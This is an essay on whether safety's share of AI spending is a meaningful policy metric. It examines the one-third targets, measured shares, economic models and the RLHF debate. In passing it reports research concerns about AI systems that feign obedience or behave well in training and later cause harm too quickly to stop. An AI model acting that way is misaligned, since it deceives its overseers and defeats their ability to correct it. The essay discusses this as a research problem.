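# Whether the Ratio of Safety to Capability Spending Is a Meaningful Policy Metric

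## What the ratio measures and who has proposed a target

Most government and company spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is capability spending, which goes to making AI systems more capable through larger models, better algorithms and data centres for training. A much smaller part is safety spending, which goes to making those systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release and research into why a model produces the output it does. Either kind of spending can take the form of money, staff or computing power (compute).

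The safety share is safety spending as a percentage of the whole AI budget. Since 2023, groups of prominent AI researchers have asked public funders and frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) to raise that share to at least one third. Nobody has fully measured the current share. Partial measurements range from about 2 percent of published papers to about 6 percent of one company's research compute, so the researchers were asking for a very large increase.

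Supporters of a target want a number they can use to hold spenders to account and get politicians to pay attention. Critics object that safety work and capability work feed into each other, that the field can use only so much money at once, and that the quality of research matters more than the quantity. The ratio measures an input, spending, rather than an outcome, lower risk. Much of its appeal is that the harm future AI systems might do is very hard to measure, but spending is also harder to count than it looks.

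### Shares, ratios and their uses

People quote the same fact sometimes as a share and sometimes as a safety-to-capability ratio. Write S for safety spending, C for capability spending and T for the whole budget. The share is S/T and the ratio is S/C. If every unit of the budget is either safety or capability, then T = S + C, and

ratio = share / (1 − share).

A share of one third is therefore a ratio of 1 to 2, and a share of one half is 1 to 1, or parity. A share of 20 percent is 1 to 4, 6 percent is about 1 to 16, and 2 percent is 1 to 49. Shares and ratios are easy to confuse. A government that spends a third as much on safety as on capabilities has a safety share of 25 percent, not 33.

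The ratio of safety to capability spending doesn't determine safety's share of a budget when some of the money goes to neither. A company spends compute on answering its customers' questions, for example, and a health ministry may pay for a scheduling system that advances neither safety nor capability. If a budget is split evenly between safety, capability and other spending, the safety share is one third, but the ratio is 1 to 1.

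How much this matters depends on what the ratio is used for. People who only want to describe spending need definitions of safety and total spending that stay the same from year to year. Whether 2 percent is too little is a separate question.

A ratio target is a share that a government or company pledges or is required to reach, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured. There should be a reason for the level chosen, and the definitions have to hold up when the people who report the number want it to go up. Goodhart's law is the standard warning that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it. The easiest way to raise this ratio is to relabel existing or loosely related work as safety.

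The share can also be used as a signal that safety needs more money. A scientist who tells a parliamentary committee that safety gets a few percent of spending wants the committee to conclude that it should get far more, and almost any large round fraction would convey that. Some of the disagreement over one third seems to be about whether the figure is meant as a signal or as a target.

### The calls for one third

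The two best-known calls for a target both date from October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on ensuring "safety and ethical use", which they said would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The 24 authors included two of the founders of modern machine learning and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published a revised version in 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with the same fraction and addressees.

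The paper lists the research that the money should fund. This includes ways to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing output, make systems behave predictably in new situations, and understand their inner workings. It also includes better tests for hazardous abilities and preparation for failures that so far exist only in theory, such as a system that feigns obedience. Bengio and colleagues argue that simply making AI more capable is unlikely to solve some of these problems, so they want separate funding for them. "Ethical use" is a broader phrase than this list, though. A funder could reasonably count work on bias in hiring software as ethical use, which would make the target easier to reach.

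The word "comparable" is also odd. If everything outside safety is capability spending, a one-third share for safety is half of what capabilities get. The two are equal only if another third of the budget goes to something else. The paper may assume such a split, or may use "comparable" loosely to mean "of the same order". With only two parts to the budget, parity would require half for safety, which the paper does not propose.

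The other call came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Its statement, reproduced in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says that leading AI developers should promise to spend at least "one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". It says that government agencies should fund AI safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion".

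The second request is the important one for public budgets, but it is harder to pin down because the signatories did not specify the total that the proportion refers to. It could be everything a government spends on AI research, including military research, or only what it gives to universities and non-profit bodies. The English and Chinese versions of the statement also differ slightly. In the Chinese version, the signatories ask developers to spend a third of their AI research funds on safety *research*, while the English wording is only "AI safety". A company with a large team that blocks misuse of its products could count that team under the English wording but would struggle to do so under the Chinese.

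Neither document derives the figure. Bengio and colleagues cite sources elsewhere in the paper, but they give no calculation or reference for the fraction, and the sentence that contains it offers only "Given the stakes" as a reason. The Ditchley signatories wrote that adequate safety will take "immense research progress", which supports a large number but not this one in particular. The two calls are not independent judgments, since they came out in the same month and six people (Bengio, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell) put their names to both.

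The one-third figure was probably a deliberate signal phrased as a target. It is large enough to call safety a main activity, yet it leaves capabilities the larger part. This is a guess about motive, and the people who proposed it may have had better reasons that they did not publish. But anyone who wants to write one third into a budget law will have to supply their own derivation.

The figure also changed on its way into the press. Verdict (2023), a business technology site, reported that businesses should spend a third of their *total* R&D budgets on AI safety and governance. Consider a carmaker that spends 1,000 units on research, 60 of them on AI. A third of its AI research is 20 units. A third of its total research is 333, more than five times its whole AI budget. (The paper addressed major tech companies, so it did not have carmakers in view in the first place.)

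### One budget, several shares

Even careful readers of the original wording would have trouble applying it to a real budget. For example, a government might spend 1,000 units a year on AI research, including 30 on the safety of advanced AI and 60 on the defence ministry's reliability work, such as preventing drones from mistaking tractors for tanks. Outside the research budget, it might spend 2,000 units on public compute, which is data centres for universities and firms. Its safety share depends on whether officials count the reliability work in the numerator and the public compute in the denominator.

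| What counts as safety | Share of AI research (1,000) | Share of research plus public compute (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone (30) | 3% | 1% |
| Safety research and defence reliability (90) | 9% | 3% |

Every figure in the table is correct, though the two 3 percent figures, at the top left and bottom right, describe quite different things. An opposition politician will quote 1 percent and the defence minister will quote 9 percent, both truthfully.

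Each choice has decent arguments on both sides. Reliable military software is less likely to kill the wrong people, but the defence ministry would have paid for it anyway because it needs accurate weapons, and it does little about the risks that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. If the ministry starts calling it safety research only after someone sets a target, that is relabelling. Public compute is even harder to classify. The 1 percent figure is right only if no safety researchers use the machines. If safety projects use 5 percent of the capacity, that adds 100 units, and the narrow share of the whole becomes 130 out of 3,000, or 4.3 percent. Most of the country's safety spending would then be in a budget line whose title doesn't mention safety.

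These choices decide what a one-third target would cost. If the ratio counts only research and the government moves money within a fixed budget, safety spending has to rise from 30 units to 333. If the government instead adds new money and leaves the other 970 units of research as they are, safety spending has to reach 485, because the new money also enlarges the total. If the total includes public compute and the government adds no new money, the target is 1,000 units, as much as the entire research budget. Under the narrowest reading of the Ditchley request, only grants to universities and non-profits would count. If those come to 400 of the 1,000 units, a third is 133. The range from 133 to 1,000 comes entirely from the definitions.

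Growth in AI research makes the share more misleading. Suppose that over five years the government doubles its safety research, from 30 units to 60, while AI research as a whole quadruples, from 1,000 to 4,000. The safety share falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, and someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the government had lost interest in safety.

If safety spending rises from 30 to 60 units while its share of the budget halves, it is unclear whether safety work has fallen behind. If every stronger system brings its own hazards and needs its own tests, safety work has to keep up with the rest of the budget, and the halved share is bad news. If the main safety problems are a more or less fixed set of scientific questions, researchers will answer them faster with 60 units than with 30. Because the right measure depends on which view is correct, a sensible government would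 publish both the share and the absolute amount.

### What the measured shares count

Few measurements of safety's share exist, and one of the most quoted counts research papers rather than money. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, and Semafor reported it in 2024. The Observatory found that safety accounted for about 2 percent of AI research papers worldwide. The share was 5 percent for American authors, or roughly 8,600 of 172,621 papers from 2017 to 2021, and 1 percent for Chinese authors. The 2024 version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues cites the Observatory's almanac of safety research. That evidence supports the complaint that safety gets little, but it cannot support one third as the remedy, since a share of 2 percent is equally compatible with a proper level of 5 percent or 50 percent.

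The Georgetown researchers worked from a database of 260 million scholarly articles and counted a paper as safety research if experts would consider it highly relevant to the topic. Their definition covers more than catastrophic risk, so a count limited to that risk would presumably come out below 2 percent. The Observatory's parent centre has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. This funding seems unlikely to have influenced the result, because a funder with that outlook might prefer a small number and the broad definition makes the number larger.

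More seriously, paper counts are a poor proxy for spending. A paper by two doctoral students counts the same as one that used a month of computing on a large cluster. Companies also leave much of their work unpublished. Semafor noted that big technology companies were publishing less than before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor. The paper count overstates safety's share of the work if companies withhold capability results more than safety results, and understates it if they do the reverse, but outsiders can't tell which is happening.

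As with the invented budget, the 2 percent share also hides the trend, and it hides the number of papers too. Safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, and Semafor's commentary observed that 30,000 of them in five years could sound like a lot for such a young technology.

Compute is closer to what frontier developers spend. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which set out three things that outsiders should be able to track, including how a company divides its compute. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that in a sample week in July safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out.

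Infobae's Spanish-language agency report *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) adds that the week was 13 to 20 July. It also lists what the company counted as safety, including alignment (getting a system's behaviour to match what people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) and evaluation tests.

Readers have confused the two percentages, which are shares of different totals. The 6 percent is a share of all AI research compute, and the 12 percent is a share of only the research compute that AI agents direct. If all research compute is 1,000 units, safety gets 60. If AI agents direct 300 of those units, 12 percent of 300 is 36 units, and the other 24 units of safety work are about 3.4 percent of the remaining 700. The two percentages therefore can't be added, and the company did not give them as a range. Safety work directed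 by agents can't exceed all safety work, so 12 percent of the agents' pool is at most 60 units, and the pool is at most half of research compute.

Two news reports got this wrong in different ways. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That changes the total from research compute to all compute, including the large amount used to serve customers. It also changes the activity from research to monitoring, which means watching systems in use. If Anthropic had 1,500 total units of compute, the Bloomberg version would put 90 to 180 units into monitoring, where the company would have reported 60 units of safety research.

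A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 6 percent correctly but described the 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. By that description, the 12 percent is not a safety figure.

Reuters and Infobae agree, as does a Hebrew report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *אנתרופיק מציגה*, which states both bases explicitly, so there is little doubt about the right reading. But it took a comparison of five accounts in three languages to settle what two numbers meant, even though the company had volunteered them. If a ministry reported its safety share once a year, in one sentence of a press release, the figure could be just as hard to interpret.

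The 6 percent figure covers a single week, and any large training run that week would have lowered the safety share. Anthropic also calculated the figure itself, though it has promised to give outside evaluators access to check figures like these. It expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together.

Two features of the count make the figure look low. According to Soni, the company called its numbers conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Infobae reports that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. A company could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still show 6 percent by this measure. Compute is the right unit for judging how fast capabilities will advance, but a doubtful one for judging how much effort goes into safety.

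The rule for classifying mixed work matters as much as the choice of unit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that companies publish audited accounts of their compute, perhaps every two weeks, mainly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. They would class any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. The same company would therefore report a lower safety share than under a rule that classes mixed work by its larger effect and counts ties as capability work.

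Their made-up example of such an account shows that even with complete data, the ratio depends on what counts as safety and which compute is included in the total. Of the company's compute, 64 percent goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to classifiers that watch for misuse and 19 percent to serving customers. Another 2 percent serves customers but feeds back into training, and 7 percent is idle. If the non-capability research is all safety research, safety gets 4 percent of total compute, or 6 percent of research compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety raises its share to 8 percent of the total, or 11 percent if the total excludes idle compute and compute that serves customers.

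The ratio can also rise without any increase in compute for safety. Dean and Larsen imagine a company that slows down until capabilities research takes only 20 percent of its compute. If other research stayed at 4 percent, that research's share of research compute would rise from 6 percent to about 17 percent.

Auditors would help, up to a point. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That may well be accurate enough for their purpose, since a fall in capabilities research from about two thirds of compute to a fifth would show up clearly. A safety share is much smaller. If their 6 percent means percentage points of total compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 percent share that non-capability research gets in their example.

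## Whether economic theory gives a correct ratio

The measured shares can't show whether safety gets too little money, because they don't measure what additional spending would buy. In economic theory, a funder should move money to the use where an additional unit buys more value, until the last unit spent buys equal value in both uses.

Suppose a funder spends 95 units on capability and 5 on safety, and one more unit would produce benefits worth 2 if spent on capability and 6 if spent on safety. Moving a unit from capability to safety then gains 4. As the funder moves more money, the remaining safety projects become less valuable and the capability projects it cuts become more valuable. At some point the two values meet, perhaps with 12 units in safety and perhaps with 40. The size of the starting gap doesn't determine where they meet, and safety's smaller budget is not in itself evidence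 that the funder should spend more on it.

A company that sets its own safety budget has a reason to spend too little. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would cut the expected harm from a model by $5 million, but $4.5 million of that harm would fall on people outside the company. The company would save only $500,000 by spending $1 million, so it skips the tests, and society loses a net $4 million.

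In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work), while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. When more companies share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Past a certain number of competitors, companies race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off, presumably because a company that held back would still face its rivals' risks. This is a good argument that companies left alone will choose too low a safety share, but it doesn't establish how much too low, which depends on the size of the harm and on what safety spending achieves.

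The same reasoning can imply a much higher safety share for a government than for the whole economy. Imagine an economy that spends 1,000 units on AI. Companies spend 900 on capability and 50 on safety, and the government spends the other 50. If the best share for the whole economy were 20 percent, or 200 units, the government could put its entire budget into safety and the total would still reach only 100. A government that copied the 20 percent figure would give 10 units to safety and 40 to capability work, much of which companies would have paid for anyway. Companies would not fund some capability work, such as AI for weather forecasting, so 100 percent would also be too high. The calls for one third nevertheless apply the same fraction to companies and governments.

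### Two small models

The simplest model with an exact answer treats value as a product. Let c be the capability share of a budget and s the safety share, with c + s = 1, and let

value = c^α · s^β.

The exponents α and β measure how much each kind of spending matters. If safety spending rises by 1 percent, value rises by about β percent. An extra unit of capability adds α · value / c, and an extra unit of safety adds β · value / s. Setting these equal gives s/c = β/α, and so

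best safety share = β / (α + β).

With α = 0.5, the best safety share is 17 percent if β = 0.1, 33 percent if β = 0.25 and 50 percent if β = 0.5. One third is right when a 1 percent rise in safety spending is worth half as much as a 1 percent rise in capability spending. A share of 6 percent is right only if β is about 0.03, and a share of 2 percent only if β is about 0.01. I know of no measurement that would show which β is right, and it is hard to see how anyone would make one, since "value" here has to cover both better medicines and avoided disasters.

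If the budget grows tenfold, the best share in this model stays the same, because value rises by the same factor for every split. A funder who assumes the product formula therefore also assumes that a constant correct share exists.

Suppose instead that safety is a fixed job that costs 100 units, and that money beyond that buys nothing. The job might be to invent one reliable method, usable on every later model, for checking what a model is trying to do. The right share is then 10 percent of a budget of 1,000 and 1 percent of a budget of 10,000. A one-third rule would waste 233 units of the smaller budget and 3,233 of the larger. With a budget of 200, it would provide only 67 of the 100 units needed.

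A constant correct share exists if safety is like the product model, but not if it is a fixed amount of work. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

### If safety gets harder as systems improve

Real safety work probably lies between a fixed job and one that grows in step with everything else, and it may even grow faster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of racing developers in which a single number controls this. Each developer buys compute and divides it into C for capability and S for safety. Leaving out constants, their formulas are

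performance = C^b

safety = S^a / performance^θ.

Here a and b measure how fast each kind of work improves with compute. (Jensen and colleagues write α and β, which would clash with the product model's notation.) The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance of avoiding one.

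The formulas imply that if capability compute grows tenfold, safety compute has to grow by a factor of 10^(θb/a) to keep the odds the same. For example, if a equals b and a developer with 90 units in capability and 10 in safety raises capability compute to 900, its safety compute has to rise to 10 × 10^θ units.

| θ | Safety compute needed for the same odds | Resulting safety share |
|---|---|---|
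| 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 316 | 26% |

The top row shows the fixed job again. The original 10 percent share keeps the odds steady only when θ is 1. If θ is higher, a developer that holds its share constant while it grows becomes more dangerous. For example, with a = b = 0.5 and θ = 2, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71. Odds of 3 to 1 fall to about 2.1 to 1, which lowers the probability of avoiding a disaster from 75 to 68 percent, even though the safety share doesn't change.

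Jensen and colleagues use this to ask what happens when compute gets more expensive, for instance because a government taxes it. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone. For identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than a/b. In that case, safety falls when developers scale everything up, so a price rise improves safety by making them scale down. When θ is below a/b, the same tax makes disaster more likely, because developers cut back on safety work that was keeping pace with performance.

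They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can be cautious without falling behind. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. A developer's safety spending depends on how close its competitors are, so a government can change it without setting a ratio target.

This theory has little data behind it. Jensen and colleagues support the safety formula with a few benchmark results and acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They solved the model by computer at many parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them, which is not a mathematical proof. The value of θ for real systems is unknown.

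### A share of national income

Economists have had more success with the different question of how much a whole society should give up to lower the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of national income, through lost economic activity, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of people. Jones argues that if the risk from AI is at least as large, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile.

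His model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. This person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. US agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. The best spending then satisfies

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

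Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones's rough lower bounds are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which multiply to 1.8 percent.

The full model's baseline case assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best spending is then 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent.

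Because he doesn't know the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and exactly zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's baseline figure of 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years looks too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. American income per person is about 85,000 dollars, so the spending comes to about 134,000 dollars each. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about 33,000 dollars if a life is worth 10 million. Jones's own introduction suggests paying 5 to 10 percent of income a year to avoid the *whole* 1 percent risk. The baseline figure is probably too high because his formula compares the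 value of a life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years count, I calculate that the selfish person should spend nothing in the baseline case. If the risk is 5 percent, the lower of the two median answers Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers, the best spending is about 8 percent. Large spending can therefore still be justified, as Jones concludes, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline.

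Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Even a precise answer would give safety spending as a share of national income, not of AI spending. Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed, and the person in his model chooses between safety and consumption, so the model has no capability spending to compare with. In a country of 10 million people with American incomes, one percent of national income is 8.5 billion dollars. If that is the right amount for safety, it is half of AI spending when public and private spending total 17 billion, and a quarter if that total doubles the next year. If only a government research programme of 1 billion is counted, the same amount is more than eight times the whole programme. Jones closes by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research,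 which would tie safety funding to the size of the industry, but he doesn't work out a rate.

### Dividing one company's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) does include capability in its model, along with customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and takes responsibility for having checked them.

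The model covers one frontier developer during a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. The developer's compute doubles every six months. It starts with 50 percent of that compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. With this split, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts.

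Some of the danger builds up with each month that a system of a given ability is in use, and the rest comes with each increase in ability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on. Half of the learning comes from watching deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up total learning by only 36 percent.

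A regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No advance in capability may come more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months.

The extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research slows development, while taking it from customers does not. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new ability arrives, and a unit of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends.

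Who should give up compute depends on how much of the released compute customers can use when research ends. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from delay and do better to give up some service now. If they can't use more than the 45 percent they already had, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

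This threshold depends on quantities that are hard to know. If customers' benefit from extra service tails off more slowly than Gan assumes, the threshold drops to 43 percent. If it tails off faster, the threshold rises above 100 percent, which means that research should always contribute. The same happens if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the remaining 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

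If the developer has to keep its shares constant, the best safety share is 14.8 percent of all compute, or 23 percent of research compute, when the compute for safety comes from customers. When capability research also gives up compute, the shares are 14.3 and 26 percent respectively. These figures are below one third, but they depend heavily on how much service the regulator lets customers lose. When Gan looks for a single share to fix in advance, with customers able to use all the released compute, it is 14.5 percent of total compute if they may lose 11.5 percent of their service. It rises to 30.5 percent if they may lose 34.5 percent, and to 41.5 percent if they may lose 69.1 percent. The regulator therefore has to make a political choice about how much service customers may lose before the model can produce a share.

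Gan also finds that safety's share of compute shouldn't be constant. Safety knowledge protects against all the danger that comes after it, so it is worth much more early than near the end. A unit of compute for customers is worth more later, when models are better and total compute is larger. In the best customer-funded plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls step by step to its 5 percent minimum, which it reaches at about month 15 by Gan's formulas. Audits in months 2 and 16 would therefore find very different shares, even if the company followed the best plan throughout.

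The advice to spend early could fail if, as models improved over the takeoff, safety research became more than three times as productive. That might happen if researchers can learn little about dangerous systems until they have one to study. The advice also relies on Gan's assumption that researchers learn no more from a given safety share when total compute is larger. I find this doubtful, since a 5 percent share is eight times as much compute at the end of the 18 months as at the start.

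Taking compute from customers and spending it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, while spending a constant share lowers it only to 58 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, early spending lowers it to 14 percent.

These risks are assumptions, not estimates from data. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and the 25 percent is Gan's lower alternative. Gan also followed the group's judgment in setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, early spending leaves it at 58 percent. If the pause would cut it to 30 percent, early spending leaves it at 43 percent. The size of the benefit therefore depends largely on what Gan assumes. The plan cuts the total danger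 over the takeoff by about half in both the 75 percent and the 25 percent case, because Gan changes only the starting level of risk and holds the proportional effect of safety work fixed. The model can still show how the best division of compute changes with the assumptions.

### Choosing a share without knowing the best one

A funder has to set this year's budget, and with it some safety share, before anyone has measured β or θ. A rough rule could still be sensible if getting the share somewhat wrong loses little value. The table uses the product model with α = 0.5 to show how much of the best possible value a funder achieves with a share of one third and with a share of 5 percent.

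| β | Best share | Value achieved with one third | Value achieved with 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 96% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 100% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 44% |

Over this range, a funder who picks one third never loses more than 15 percent of the possible value, while one who picks 5 percent can lose more than half. The value hardly changes near the best share, so the funder does not need to find it exactly. A rule of one quarter has a slightly smaller worst loss than one third, about 13 percent. These results support a substantial share but not a particular fraction.

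This case is weaker than it looks in the table. The product formula assumes that value drops to zero as safety spending does, which makes low shares look very bad, and it leaves out the possibility that safety needs a fixed amount of spending whatever the budget. If it does, a one-third rule wastes nearly a third of a budget of 10,000, and the waste grows with the budget. A funder who adopts a rough rule should plan to revisit it when the budget has doubled or tripled, since the two models' recommendations diverge at that point.

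Gan also tests a constant share when the regulator knows how much service customers may lose but not how safety research works, and has to fix the shares in advance. Gan tries 13 versions of the technology. Safety research may be more or less productive, for instance, or its lessons may lose some of their value as models get stronger. A share's shortfall in each version is how much worse it does than the best constant share for that version, and the regulator picks the share whose largest shortfall across the 13 is smallest. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

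Much of this apparently strong support for committing to a fixed share comes from the limit on lost service. In the main case where customers pay, the best choice is to put as much compute into safety as the limit allows, whether safety research works well or badly, so better information about its productivity wouldn't change the decision. The 0.28 points is also the difference between two constant shares. In the baseline version, a constant share is nearly 7 points worse than one that starts high and falls.

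The result changes when safety work also speeds up capability research. Gan supposes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does. Safety work then offsets part of the service loss it causes by bringing better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew this could require more of it within the same limit on lost service. A regulator who doesn't know sets the safety share too low, by up to 5.9 points in the main case. Finding out whether safety work has this side effect would eliminate that shortfall, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

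## Safety research that also advances capabilities

In Gan's model, a regulator who didn't know that safety work sped up capability research set the safety share too low. Critics of ratio targets draw the opposite lesson from the same side effect. Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Much safety work makes AI models more useful or speeds up their development.
2. People who report a safety share count all of that work as safety.
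3. Therefore a higher safety share need not mean a better balance between safety and capability.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the premises. Not everyone counts mixed work as safety. Anthropic put compute that served both purposes equally under capability, and Dean and Larsen would put all mixed work there. But Anthropic had no target to meet, and a company or ministry with a target will be tempted to count mixed work as safety. How much safety work also advances capabilities is an empirical question, and people have argued about it most over one training method.

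### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages continue that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it behave more like an assistant. People compare several of the model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes many more answers, and the developer adjusts it toward the ones the reward model scores highly. This lets a limited number of human judgments shape a very large number of practice answers.

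Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he says he thought the simplest plausible way to get AI to do what people want was to train it to act in ways that people judge well. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people struggle to judge consequences they don't understand, and a model could behave well in training and later cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, but before 2017 most of those he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He saw getting RLHF to work as a way to move them on to the harder problems.

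His team eventually had a version that seemed ready for products, and some members began to apply it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an analyst soon reported that it had the fastest-growing user base on record.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He doubted that others would have developed the method soon, because the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

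Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

The two disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept. But Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly to AGI research. Since Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed in a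 later footnote that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Nobody has data that would settle this. The closest thing to a test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that outsiders believed had been trained without RLHF. It was so hostile to some users that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Other commenters thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

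The safety benefit is just as hard to estimate. Christiano argues that researchers learn more from building a system and watching how it fails than from predicting its failures, and that several plans for supervising stronger systems use the same components as RLHF. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work began to succeed only with much larger models than he had expected, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method. He also says that work on RLHF isn't automatically safety work, and that researchers should be able to say which important failure it addresses.

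He also argues, more generally, that safety research should usually contribute little to capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed that progress up. This is a good argument when safety gets a few percent of the budget, but it is much weaker under a one-third target. Safety researchers would no longer be few, and companies would have a reason to pick safety projects that also improve their products.

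### Supervising work that people can't check

Scalable oversight is harder to classify than RLHF. It covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Suppose a model writes 10,000 lines of code for a bank and the reviewer has an hour to check it. A second model could point out suspicious lines, or two models could argue for and against the code while the reviewer decides which is right.

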